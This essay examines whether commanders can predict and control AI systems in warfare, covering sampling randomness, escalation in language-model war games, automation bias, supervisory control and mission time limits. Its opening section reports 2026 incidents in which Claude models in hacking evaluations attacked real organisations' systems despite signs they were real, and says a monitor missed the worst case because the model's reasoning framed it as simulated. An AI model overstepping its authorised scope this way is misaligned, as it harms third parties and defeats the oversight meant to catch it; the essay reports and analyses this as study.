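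In 2026, AI systems broke into real computers while developers were testing them. In July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases. Anthropic later found a fourth. Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises that involve retrieving a secret piece of text from a target machine. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they attacked real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access.

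Anthropic first explained its cases as operational failures, in which the models had accepted what they were told. It revised this in a longer assessment in September, which found that there had been plenty of signs that the surroundings were real, and that the models had tended to dismiss or misread them in ways that let the task continue. One model recognised its target as a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise covered it. Another stopped when it realised its target was real, but mostly carried on when researchers reran the episode from earlier points. In the most serious case, stronger signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

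The assessment found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened. The evidence is mixed on whether the behaviour came from a training reward for completing tasks regardless of the consequences. Anthropic found the same biased reasoning in training records, but it did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single root cause. Its tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe, and none had combined mixed signals about what was real with an exercise that had no legitimate solution. Armed forces also rely on simulated exercises, so they need to know whether a system will notice when an exercise has become real.

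### Different answers to the same question

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

probability of a token is proportional to e^(score ÷ temperature)

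A model that picks its words by random sampling can give different recommendations to two officers who ask the same question, even if its weights have not changed. Suppose the only serious candidates for its recommendation are "blockade", with a score of 2, and "strike", with a score of 1. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model writes "blockade" 73 percent of the time. At 0.5, it does so 88 percent of the time, and at zero it always does.

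*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model gives different answers to the same prompt. It asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, with variations in country and framing that produced 9,514 prompts. Each model received every prompt five times at a temperature of 1. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of prompts. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

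Agreement across all five runs is a strict test. A model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt would give that answer in all five runs only about 44 percent of the time. The experiment also shuffled the order of the options on each run, so some of the disagreement may come from the order rather than chance. But a commander who asks once will usually see only one answer and cannot tell whether it is the most common one.

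Lowering the temperature is the obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a war game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored how far it escalated. Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average score by 48 percent and made the results less varied. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. The results come from one model and ten runs per setting, and the scoring did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims.

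Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets 0.1. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how the size of a batch can change the way the server adds up the numbers for each request. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks.

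*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that researchers at Thinking Machines sent one request to a large model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small early differences can grow into different chains of thought. Reproducing an answer may therefore require knowing what else the server was processing at the time, in addition to having the weights and the exact question. Engineers can remove this source of variation by using calculations that do not depend on which requests are processed together, but these calculations are slower.

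Even with the randomness removed, a model is still sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) ran an early experiment on this in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, comparing models' written advice on a crisis over Taiwan. For most of the models tested, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did. A consistent model is also not necessarily restrained. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, though in under 2 percent of responses.

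### Systems that respond to one another

Suppose two countries share a border, and each uses software that recommends responses 10 percent stronger than the other side's last move. A tester who examined one program alone would see a mild overreaction. If both countries follow the advice, the twentieth response is about 6.7 times as strong as the first move (1.1²⁰).

Such an exchange escalates when the product of the two programs' response strengths is greater than 1 and dies down when it is less than 1. If a program that responds at 1.3 times the level it detects faces one that responds at 0.7 times, the product is 0.91 and the exchange dies down. If the same program faces one that responds at 0.9 times, the product is 1.17 and the exchange escalates. Its developers cannot tell which will happen without knowing how the rival's software behaves.

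*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight interacting copies of the same language model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models, running each ten times in every starting scenario. All five built up their armed forces, and none showed a significant move towards de-escalation. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and these jumps were hard to predict from earlier turns.

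These models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar results in 12 newer ones. In both experiments it is hard to separate the effect of interaction from the models' own tendencies, because an aggressive model would score highly against almost any neighbour.

Payne's games offer a better comparison, because each model met different opponents. Claude playing against itself reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and the game ended by the seventh. GPT-5.2 playing against itself lasted all 40 turns. Across the tournament, opponents de-escalated after a nuclear-level action only 25 percent of the time. Each model played itself only once, so the contrast between those two games could be luck, but it fits the arithmetic of the border example, in which the outcome depends as much on the pairing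 as on the program.

### What changes as systems improve

Some systems surprise people much less than these experiments suggest. Probasco and colleagues point out that a tool is easier to test and harder to misuse when its task is narrow and well defined, such as working out which areas a sniper could see from a given point. Even general-purpose models can be consistent on some subjects. The eight models that so often gave inconsistent answers about escalation gave the same answer all five times on 99 percent of prompts about whether a country should seek nuclear weapons.

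Testing a narrow system for a long time helps, but it does not rule out surprises. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that the Patriot was a mature system with decades of testing behind it. When the system's assumptions stopped holding, its operators had no way to question the sensor data.

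More capable systems do make fewer mistakes of some kinds, most clearly those caused by accidental distribution shift. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP and an older recogniser both scored about 76 percent on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in odd places, CLIP scored 72 percent and the older recogniser 33 percent. CLIP's broader training data covered more of the variation found in the world. But even broad training data cannot include a vehicle or a disguise that first appeared after the data was collected.

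Later Claude models also behaved better in a simulated version of the 2026 incidents. The model behind the most serious case took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer ones did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because, before doing harm, the newer models always stated that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication. Such behaviour also seems to be rare outside unusual tests, since Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as the four.

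A lower error rate does not always mean fewer errors, because people use better systems more. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection program that judges 95 percent of pictures correctly but has to check 30 pictures for each object. If the errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake on about 79 percent of objects (1 − 0.95³⁰). Similarly, suppose a targeting staff processes 100 targets a day and gets 20 percent wrong, then adopts software that gets 1 percent wrong and processes 5,000. The daily number of wrong targets rises from 20 to 50.

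The latest public accuracy figures for the Maven platform date from 2024, when it identified 60 percent of objects correctly and human analysts identified 84 percent. Kane and Chaudhry note that nobody outside the programme can say whether that gap has since closed. Use of the system has grown greatly since then.

Random variation depends more on engineering choices than on capability. Developers can lower the temperature and make the calculations repeatable. A close decision between two options will then be consistent, but no better founded. Flawed rewards are a harder problem. A more capable model may interpret its designers' intent more accurately, but it is also better at finding gaps in the scoring. Anthropic says reducing this behaviour becomes harder as models advance. One of its monitoring programs would have missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led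 the monitor to treat the situation as unreal.

The problems of deception and interaction may not shrink at all as systems improve, because both depend on what other people build. A better recogniser resists the old stickers, but the enemy can use better software to design new ones. When one country upgrades the program that advises it in a crisis, its rival's program has not been tested against the new version.

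## Whether command requires prediction

Officers answer for what their forces do, so a system that surprises them is a problem for command as well as for engineering. The worry amounts to a short argument:

1. To command a force, an officer has to foresee the effects of an order.
2. Nobody can foresee the effects of sending a learned system into action.
3. So nobody can properly command a learned system.

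The ICRC holds a milder version of the view that command requires prediction. It says commanders will find it hard to meet their legal obligations if they cannot foresee what activating an autonomous weapon will do. It doubts that such weapons could be lawful "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

The second premise is false as stated. A commander who knows that a recogniser fails in snow can foresee fairly well how it will behave on a summer road. But learned systems do have failures that nobody has found yet, and a commander often cannot tell whether current conditions will trigger one. This narrower premise supports keeping a system out of conditions in which nobody has tested it, but not rejecting all learned systems.

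Whether the first premise is true depends on how much foresight it requires. Command can't require an officer to foresee every act, or no army would ever have been under command. A colonel who sends a company to hold a village does not know which house the soldiers will enter first or whom they will shoot at. But an officer does need some idea of what the force might do, how likely that is and how bad it could be. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against the military advantage they anticipate, which they cannot do if they have no idea what a weapon will do.

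### Correcting instead of foreseeing

A driver on a windy road steers by noticing when the car drifts and turning the wheel, without forecasting each gust. If commanders can correct a system in the same way, they may not need to foresee much of what it does.

Supervisory control relies on this. Of the ICRC's three conditions for it (awareness, time and a means of intervening), time is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a system starts to misbehave, and the supervisor takes eight seconds to notice and seven to decide, after which the order takes five seconds to get through. Stopping the system takes 20 seconds in all, and during that time it carries on:

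actions before the stop = stopping time ÷ time between actions

| What the supervisor is watching | Time between actions | Actions before a 20-second stop |
|---|---|---|
| One fast system | 2 seconds | 10 |
| One slow system | 10 minutes | Probably none (about a 1 in 30 chance of one) |
| Thirty slow systems with the same fault | 20 seconds on average | About 1 |

The last row matters because armed forces want one person to supervise many machines. That person may have time to correct any one machine but not the whole group.

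The arithmetic also leaves out the first mistake, which is often what alerts the supervisor. Correction works well when that mistake does almost no harm, as when a reconnaissance drone photographs the wrong field. But stopping an armed drone after it hits a clinic can only prevent a second strike, not undo the first.

Human crews can also act before their commanders understand what is happening. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute at two of the US Navy's own jets over the Red Sea, hitting one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*. A voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The radio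 worked and the captain had the authority to order a halt, but the people in charge did not have a clear picture of the situation until after both missiles had been fired.

Stopping a machine can itself do harm. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, and the ICRC warns that switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot has lost track of the situation. It cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the confused crew stalled the aircraft.

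Correction also requires some prediction. The ICRC says a supervisor has to know how the system will behave next to judge when to step in, and this requires knowing what its surroundings will be like. Engineers call this predictive control. Supervision changes how far ahead someone has to predict. With a 20-second stopping time, the supervisor mainly needs to predict the next 20 seconds, which is far easier than predicting a whole mission. But if the enemy jams the link to a drone, the stopping time becomes the rest of the flight, so someone has to have predicted the whole flight before launch.

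Designers can give the machine a way to stop itself. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a US rule that a weapon should ask for further input or break off if it cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions. But the software has to detect the problem first. If a recogniser gives a combine harvester a score of 0.9 for "tank", there is no sign of an error, so the rule would not take effect.

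The ICRC prefers to leave the choice of target with a person. Failing that, it suggests building in an alert and a guaranteed pause before each attack. The pause gives the operator time to correct the system, but it is of little use against an incoming missile and does not help when the operator has lost contact with a drone.

### When the supervisor believes the machine

A supervisor who has a stop button and time to use it still won't press it if they see no reason to. They may miss a reason because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Keating (2026) explains in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people with this bias accept the system's output and overlook signs of trouble that it has not flagged.

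In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, many of the students using it missed the event, and when it gave bad advice, many followed it even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. A student experiment can't establish an error rate for trained soldiers, but it shows that adding a good aid can make people worse at catching the cases the aid gets wrong.

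Not everyone over-trusts AI. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly against its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests training could help, though people who know the most about AI may also differ in other ways.

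In 1983, a computer falsely warned the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov of a US missile launch. He rightly distrusted the warning and decided not to report it to his superiors. He later explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles than the five the computer showed. This expectation gave him a reason to doubt the computer, but a young analyst looking at an unfamiliar ship or street may have no such expectation.

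How much the bias matters depends on how many recommendations people really check. Suppose software is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a reviewer who looks carefully catches eight errors in ten:

share of wrong recommendations approved = error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught)

If the reviewer checks every recommendation, 2 percent of the approved recommendations are errors. If the reviewer checks one in ten and approves the rest unchecked, 9.2 percent are errors, which is hardly better than having no reviewer. The two procedures look the same on paper because a person approves each target in both.

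The Israeli magazine *+972* reported something close to the second procedure. As Keating recounts, it found that early in the Gaza war Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify members of Hamas, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. If *+972* is right, human approval added little control, though Israel's military has said that its analysts examine each target independently.

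A case made public in September 2026 involves advice rather than a target list. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that a report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts an incident described by CNN's sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst had AI write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the military circulated it. Armed personnel prepared to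 board the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

These details come from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment either. It is also unclear how close the two countries came to fighting, because nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding.

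Keating considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence, since CNN's account does not show what the analyst checked or why the analyst believed the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes the source harder to see and also makes it easier to be confident.

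The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. An odd answer in a chat window is likely to be questioned, but the same answer in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources, so officers further up had less reason to check it. They had the means and enough time to stop the operation, but the ICRC's first condition, awareness, was nearly not met. The episode supports the case for correction, because officials stopped a mistake that nobody had foreseen. It also shows how late correction can come when the source of a claim is hard to see.

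Checking also takes staff. On the first day of the same war, a US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and Military Times reports that inquiries centred on whether a human had verified the target. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. If a proper check took one person half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, and finishing in a day would require about 21 people working around the clock.

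Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that they had no time. Old data is also a problem in targeting without AI. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed outdated maps. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. That may catch stale entries, but it also requires staff to trust one more automatic check.

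### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Soldiers panic, misread maps, disobey and sometimes commit atrocities. Officers command them anyway, which suggests that unpredictability alone cannot make command impossible.

Armies make soldiers manageable through shared aims, training and discipline. Mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates, dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its overall approach. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sets out what mission command requires in Australian military doctrine. The commander must state an intent that covers the operation's purpose, method and desired end. Everyone must understand the problem they are trying to solve. Commander and subordinates must trust one another, and that trust depends on competence at the task.

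Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, argued in a 2017 forum post that soldiers already work much more like machines than philosophers suppose. They memorise rules of engagement, which Bogosian calls an algorithm for when they may use deadly force. Infantry often fire at an area to make the enemy take cover instead of choosing individual targets. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for risks to civilians and friendly troops, and gun crews fire at the angle they are given, but no single person reflects on whether the killing is right. Bogosian was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army at the time, but said this did not affect the argument.

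If a commander controls soldiers mainly through procedures, machines may be easier to control than soldiers. A drone does not shoot prisoners in revenge or fall asleep on watch. A government can set a drone's rules centrally and change them on every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one unit at a time to change their habits. Bogosian also expects militaries to hand decisions to machines only once the machines are at least as good as people at avoiding errors.

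That last expectation looks too hopeful, because a military may adopt a system that makes more mistakes if it is faster. In 2024, Maven was still well behind human analysts at recognising objects, and the US military went on expanding its use of the system after that.

The artillery comparison also fits hand-written programs better than learned ones. An officer can read the rules of engagement and the checks at the fire direction centre, find a gap and close it, but nobody can read a recogniser's weights this way. Although no one in the artillery chain decides everything, each person can notice that a set of coordinates looks wrong.

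Soldiers also understand what an order is for. If a drone unit has orders to stop enemy vehicles from using a road before dawn, and the road's only bridge collapses at three o'clock, soldiers who know the purpose will see that the job is done and ask for new orders. A drone set to "attack military vehicles on this road" will keep attacking the ones stranded there, and may use up ammunition that the battalion needs elsewhere. Hepworth and colleagues consider whether machines can meet each principle of mission command, and for several they answer "Yes and No".

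Newer systems weaken this reply, because a language model could well infer from a written order that a broken bridge changes how the order should be carried out. But a model may understand this and still not act on it. In the 2026 cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had plenty of evidence that they were attacking real companies, and mostly carried on with the task. An officer would therefore want to see how a model behaves when the wording of an order conflicts with its purpose, and not only whether it can explain the difference.

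Another difference between soldiers and machines is punishment. The threat of a court martial deters soldiers but not drones, and a soldier's trial can show victims that a state disowns what was done to them. Bogosian replies that when the military kills innocent people by mistake, blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were bad, and that it could fall in the same way on a machine's engineers. The Gettysburg case gives this some support, because the Navy relieved the cruiser's commanding officer in the month after the shooting. Blame of this kind gives people a reason to test and supervise their machines properly. It works less well when a fault lies in millions of weights and dozens of people each did a reasonable job of collecting the data, training the model, approving it or using it.

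Copies of an AI system share their mistakes, and this may be the difference from soldiers that matters most for control. Suppose each of 100 soldiers has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a certain kind of ambulance for an army truck. If they err independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one makes the mistake, but almost no chance that more than five do. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the weights shared by 100 drones contain a flaw that causes the same mistake. Ninety-nine times in 100, no drone makes it, and one time in 100 they all do. The average is one mistake in both cases, but a sergeant can warn the other 99 soldiers after the first error, while all 100 drones may attack before anyone discovers the flaw.

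Real drones see a target from different angles, so their errors would not match perfectly. Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, since soldiers share training, rumours and sometimes hatreds. Copying also makes a flaw easier to fix once someone has found it, because a single correction can reach every drone. Machines are easier to change than soldiers, but they can go wrong together on a scale that soldiers rarely do. A commander can limit the damage by not sending them all out at once.

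### Control or command

In diplomacy, the usual view is that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons even if they cannot foresee everything the weapons will do. Roughly, this means that a person must know enough about a use of force, and have enough power over it, to answer for it. Governments and scholars have never agreed on the details. Devitt's chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which shares its main title with the later work by Hepworth and colleagues, calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous.

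The 2012 US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "control", which US officials thought might imply constant human input, according to Firlej and Taeihagh. The US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons gave the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve every strike the system recommends. That operator controls each strike but exercises little judgement. Conversely, a commander may think hard about what a weapon should attack and then let software carry out the decision.

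Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish two meanings of control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, which they try to secure through design and testing. When jamming cuts off a drone, its commander has only indirect control, so the less an army can intervene during a flight, the better it must predict the drone's behavior beforehand.

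Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with meaningful human command. They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who manage their every move. As machines do more, people act more like commanders, who set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, control is narrower than command, which also includes responsibility, accountability and leadership.

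This describes a battalion commander's work better than a picture of someone at a joystick does. Command still requires prediction, because trust in mission command depends on competence, which an officer has to judge before relying on a subordinate. The commander of the drone unit doesn't need to know which tank the drones will hit, but does need to foresee that they will keep within the limits of the order. Settings can largely enforce the limits on place and time, while the limit to military vehicles depends on how well someone knows where the recogniser fails.

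Devitt suggests that commanders use an advance control directive to set out what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast or too slowly for people to follow. It would resemble an advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment people would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. Responsible officers would write the control directive with experts, free of time pressure, after working with the system in training, simulations and trials.

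The proposal deals with three situations in which people lose track of what a system is doing. Cyber defences may act too fast for anyone to follow, so officers would watch a simulation in slow motion and go through each decision. An underwater vehicle may cruise for weeks with nothing happening, so they would watch its simulation sped up. With a swarm, they would study its behaviour across many simulated runs and use the results to set its limits. For the drone unit, these rehearsals might lead to a rule that drones attack only vehicles moving in column on the road, and return to base if fog hides the clinic.

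A directive of this kind is valuable because it lets people think ahead at a calmer moment and gives investigators a document to compare with what happened. But when something comes up that a patient never imagined, doctors and relatives interpret the patient's directive, and nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. The rehearsals are also only as good as the simulator. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not account for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough.

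### What a commander should have known

The first premise is also supported by the fact that command includes responsibility. Devitt summarises the usual philosophical account, on which people are to blame for a result only if they acted freely, were able to decide, and could reasonably have foreseen it. So if nobody could have foreseen what a weapon did, its commander seems to escape blame, and officers would be safest from blame when using a weapon that no one understands.

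Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, applies this doctrine to military commanders who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and who failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. Under this standard, ignorance is no defence for a commander who ought to have found out about the crimes.

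Prosecutors would have trouble applying command responsibility to a machine. The doctrine presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and most crimes require a state of mind, which courts do not attribute to a drone. Prosecutors could charge the commander directly for launching it, but for most offences the Rome Statute then requires intent and knowledge, not just carelessness. An officer who carelessly launches a weapon with an undiscovered flaw might therefore not be liable under either rule. Military discipline can cover more cases, since a navy can remove a captain without a criminal conviction.

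Even where it does not strictly apply, the standard is a sensible measure of how much foresight to demand. It holds officers to what they could have learned with reasonable effort, not to perfect prediction. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, takes a similar view of intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify the accuracy of its intelligence.

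Suppose three commanders each send a recogniser that fails in snow into a snowstorm, where it attacks a convoy of ambulances. The first knew about the failure from the test report and launched anyway. The second had the report but never opened it, and should have known. The third asked about bad weather and was given only the overall score of 95 percent. The third has a fair defence, unless a reasonable officer would have kept a weapon that had not been shown to work in snow away from ambulances altogether. The people who had the snow results and did not pass them on face harder questions.

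## Limiting how long a system operates

An officer who sends a drone out for twenty minutes has much less to foresee than one who sends it out for a week. Time limits are also attractive because an army can set one without understanding the drone's model weights. How much a limit helps depends on what ends when the time runs out.

### Missions, software versions and machines

A mission lasts from the moment someone activates a system until it stops operating. A software version lasts from the day an armed force installs a set of weights until it installs another. A machine lasts until somebody destroys or scraps it. These lifespans can be very different, as some rough figures illustrate:

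| System | Mission | Software version | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | Minutes | Months | Ends with the mission |
| Reconnaissance drone | An hour or two | Months | Many flights |
| Ship's air defence | Minutes or hours in autonomous mode | Years | Decades |
| Language model advising a staff | One task | Months | Makes little difference |

When a mission ends, people can look at the surroundings again before they launch another, but the system may carry what it learned in the field into the next mission. Replacing a software version can remove a flaw in the weights, though it may also add one. Scrapping a machine gets rid of its worn motors and scratched lenses, but a flaw in the weights remains if the next machine uses the same version.

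People also disagree about when an attack starts. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, treats an attack as starting when the weapon is activated. From then on, anything in the area that fits the weapon's target profile is in danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. On a rival interpretation, an attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. A mine that lies in a road for a month before a truck sets it off would then carry out an attack lasting about a second, and a time limit on attacks would hardly restrict it.

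### Why a short mission should be easier to control

Boulanin and colleagues make most of the arguments for short missions that concern changing surroundings and tired operators. The claims that a short mission gives a system less time to fail, and less time to do harm once it has failed, rest on ordinary reliability arithmetic.

Circumstances change while a weapon is operating. Enemy soldiers may leave a house, which then stops being a lawful target. Civilians may move in next to a command post, and soldiers may surrender. The commander approved the attack based on assumptions about these circumstances, and Boulanin and colleagues argue that the attack's lawfulness depends on those assumptions staying true. The assumptions hold longer for some targets than for others. A warship, for example, remains a military object all day, while a bridge may lose its military value within an hour.

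The right time limit therefore depends on how fast a place changes. Suppose civilians cross a remote stretch of road at random, once every ten hours on average. A twenty-minute mission has about a 3 percent chance of encountering one, and a ten-hour mission about a 63 percent chance. If someone crosses every minute on average, as in a town, even a twenty-minute mission is almost certain to encounter a civilian.

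The commander's information also starts to go out of date before launch. The coordinates for the strike on the school in Minab were reportedly based on outdated intelligence, and a shorter flight would not have corrected them.

For weapons that move, time and area are hard to separate. If a drone flies straight out from its launch point, the area it could reach is:

area = π × (speed × time)²

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone with twenty minutes of flight could reach any point in about 3,500 square kilometres. Halving the flight time reduces this area to about 870 square kilometres. Keeping the full twenty minutes but confining the drone to a circle with a radius of five kilometres reduces it to 79. Boulanin and colleagues consider limits on both time and area critical for mobile weapons, and warn that even both together may not be enough. A geographic boundary works only while the drone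 can navigate, and enemies often jam satellite signals.

The ICRC concluded in 2019 that limits on time, area, task and surroundings can make the consequences of using an autonomous system more predictable. US Directive 3000.09 likewise limits attacks to a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. The ICRC also warned that machine learning makes the system's own process unpredictable, which a time limit does not change.

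Experts at the workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC report disagreed about whether limits on operating time are temporary. Some expected better technology to make them less necessary. Others thought that the law requires people to judge each attack in its context, however good the weapon becomes. Better recognition would remove some surprises, but a commander who launches a weapon for a week still can't know at launch where civilians will be days later.

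Operators also tire. Boulanin and colleagues report that human attention fades over time and that people are poor at supervising machines that rarely need intervention. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the commander in charge asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

This is a better argument for short watches than for short missions, because a fresh crew can take over a drone that is already in the air. Splitting one long mission into many simultaneous short ones could even make supervision worse. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

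people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One drone with one payload needs three people at a time, and a hundred such drones flying together need 201. An army that cannot spare that many people will watch each drone less closely.

### Dividing up the same hundred hours

Suppose a drone fails 0.001 times per hour on average, however long it has been flying:

expected failures = failures per hour × hours per machine × number of machines

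One machine flying for 100 hours has 0.1 expected failures, and so do 100 machines flying for one hour each. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent either way. Shorter missions reduce the number of failures only if they reduce the total hours flown or if the failure rate rises during a mission.

The failure rate may well rise the longer a system operates, because its surroundings change from what the planners assumed. But some failures happen at launch, such as when an operator enters the wrong boundary or loads an outdated map, and these will increase if shorter operating periods require more launches.

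| How failures arise | One mission of 100 hours | 100 missions of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 0.001 per hour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rate rises steadily from zero, averaging 0.001 over 100 hours | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Constant rate of 0.001 per hour, plus 0.002 per launch | 0.102 | 0.3 |

The hundredfold improvement in the middle row depends on someone checking the surroundings before every launch. If nobody does, each mission starts with the outdated information the previous one ended with, and most of the benefit disappears.

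The case for time limits is stronger when one measures harm instead of counting failures. Suppose a surveillance drone develops a fault that makes it report farm vehicles as tanks until the mission ends. On the 100-hour mission, the fault begins halfway through on average and lasts another 50 hours, so the drone is expected to send false reports for about 0.1 × 50 = 5 hours. On the one-hour missions, the expected time is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 hours, a hundred times less, although the number of failures is the same. This is probably the strongest reason to keep missions short, but it does not apply to a weapon that does all its damage in one explosion.

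Failures are not independent if the machines share a flaw, as with the drones that all mistake an ambulance for a truck. Suppose the 100 drones fly over the same valley in the same hour, and the weights they share cause them to fail in freezing fog, which has a 0.001 chance of forming in that hour. The expected number of failures is still 0.1, but either all 100 drones fail or none does.

Launching the drones one after another would let the unit ground the other 99 after the first failure, if someone noticed it. But that would take 100 hours and give up the advantage of attacking in numbers. Sending a few drones ahead is a compromise that works best if they meet the same conditions as the main group.

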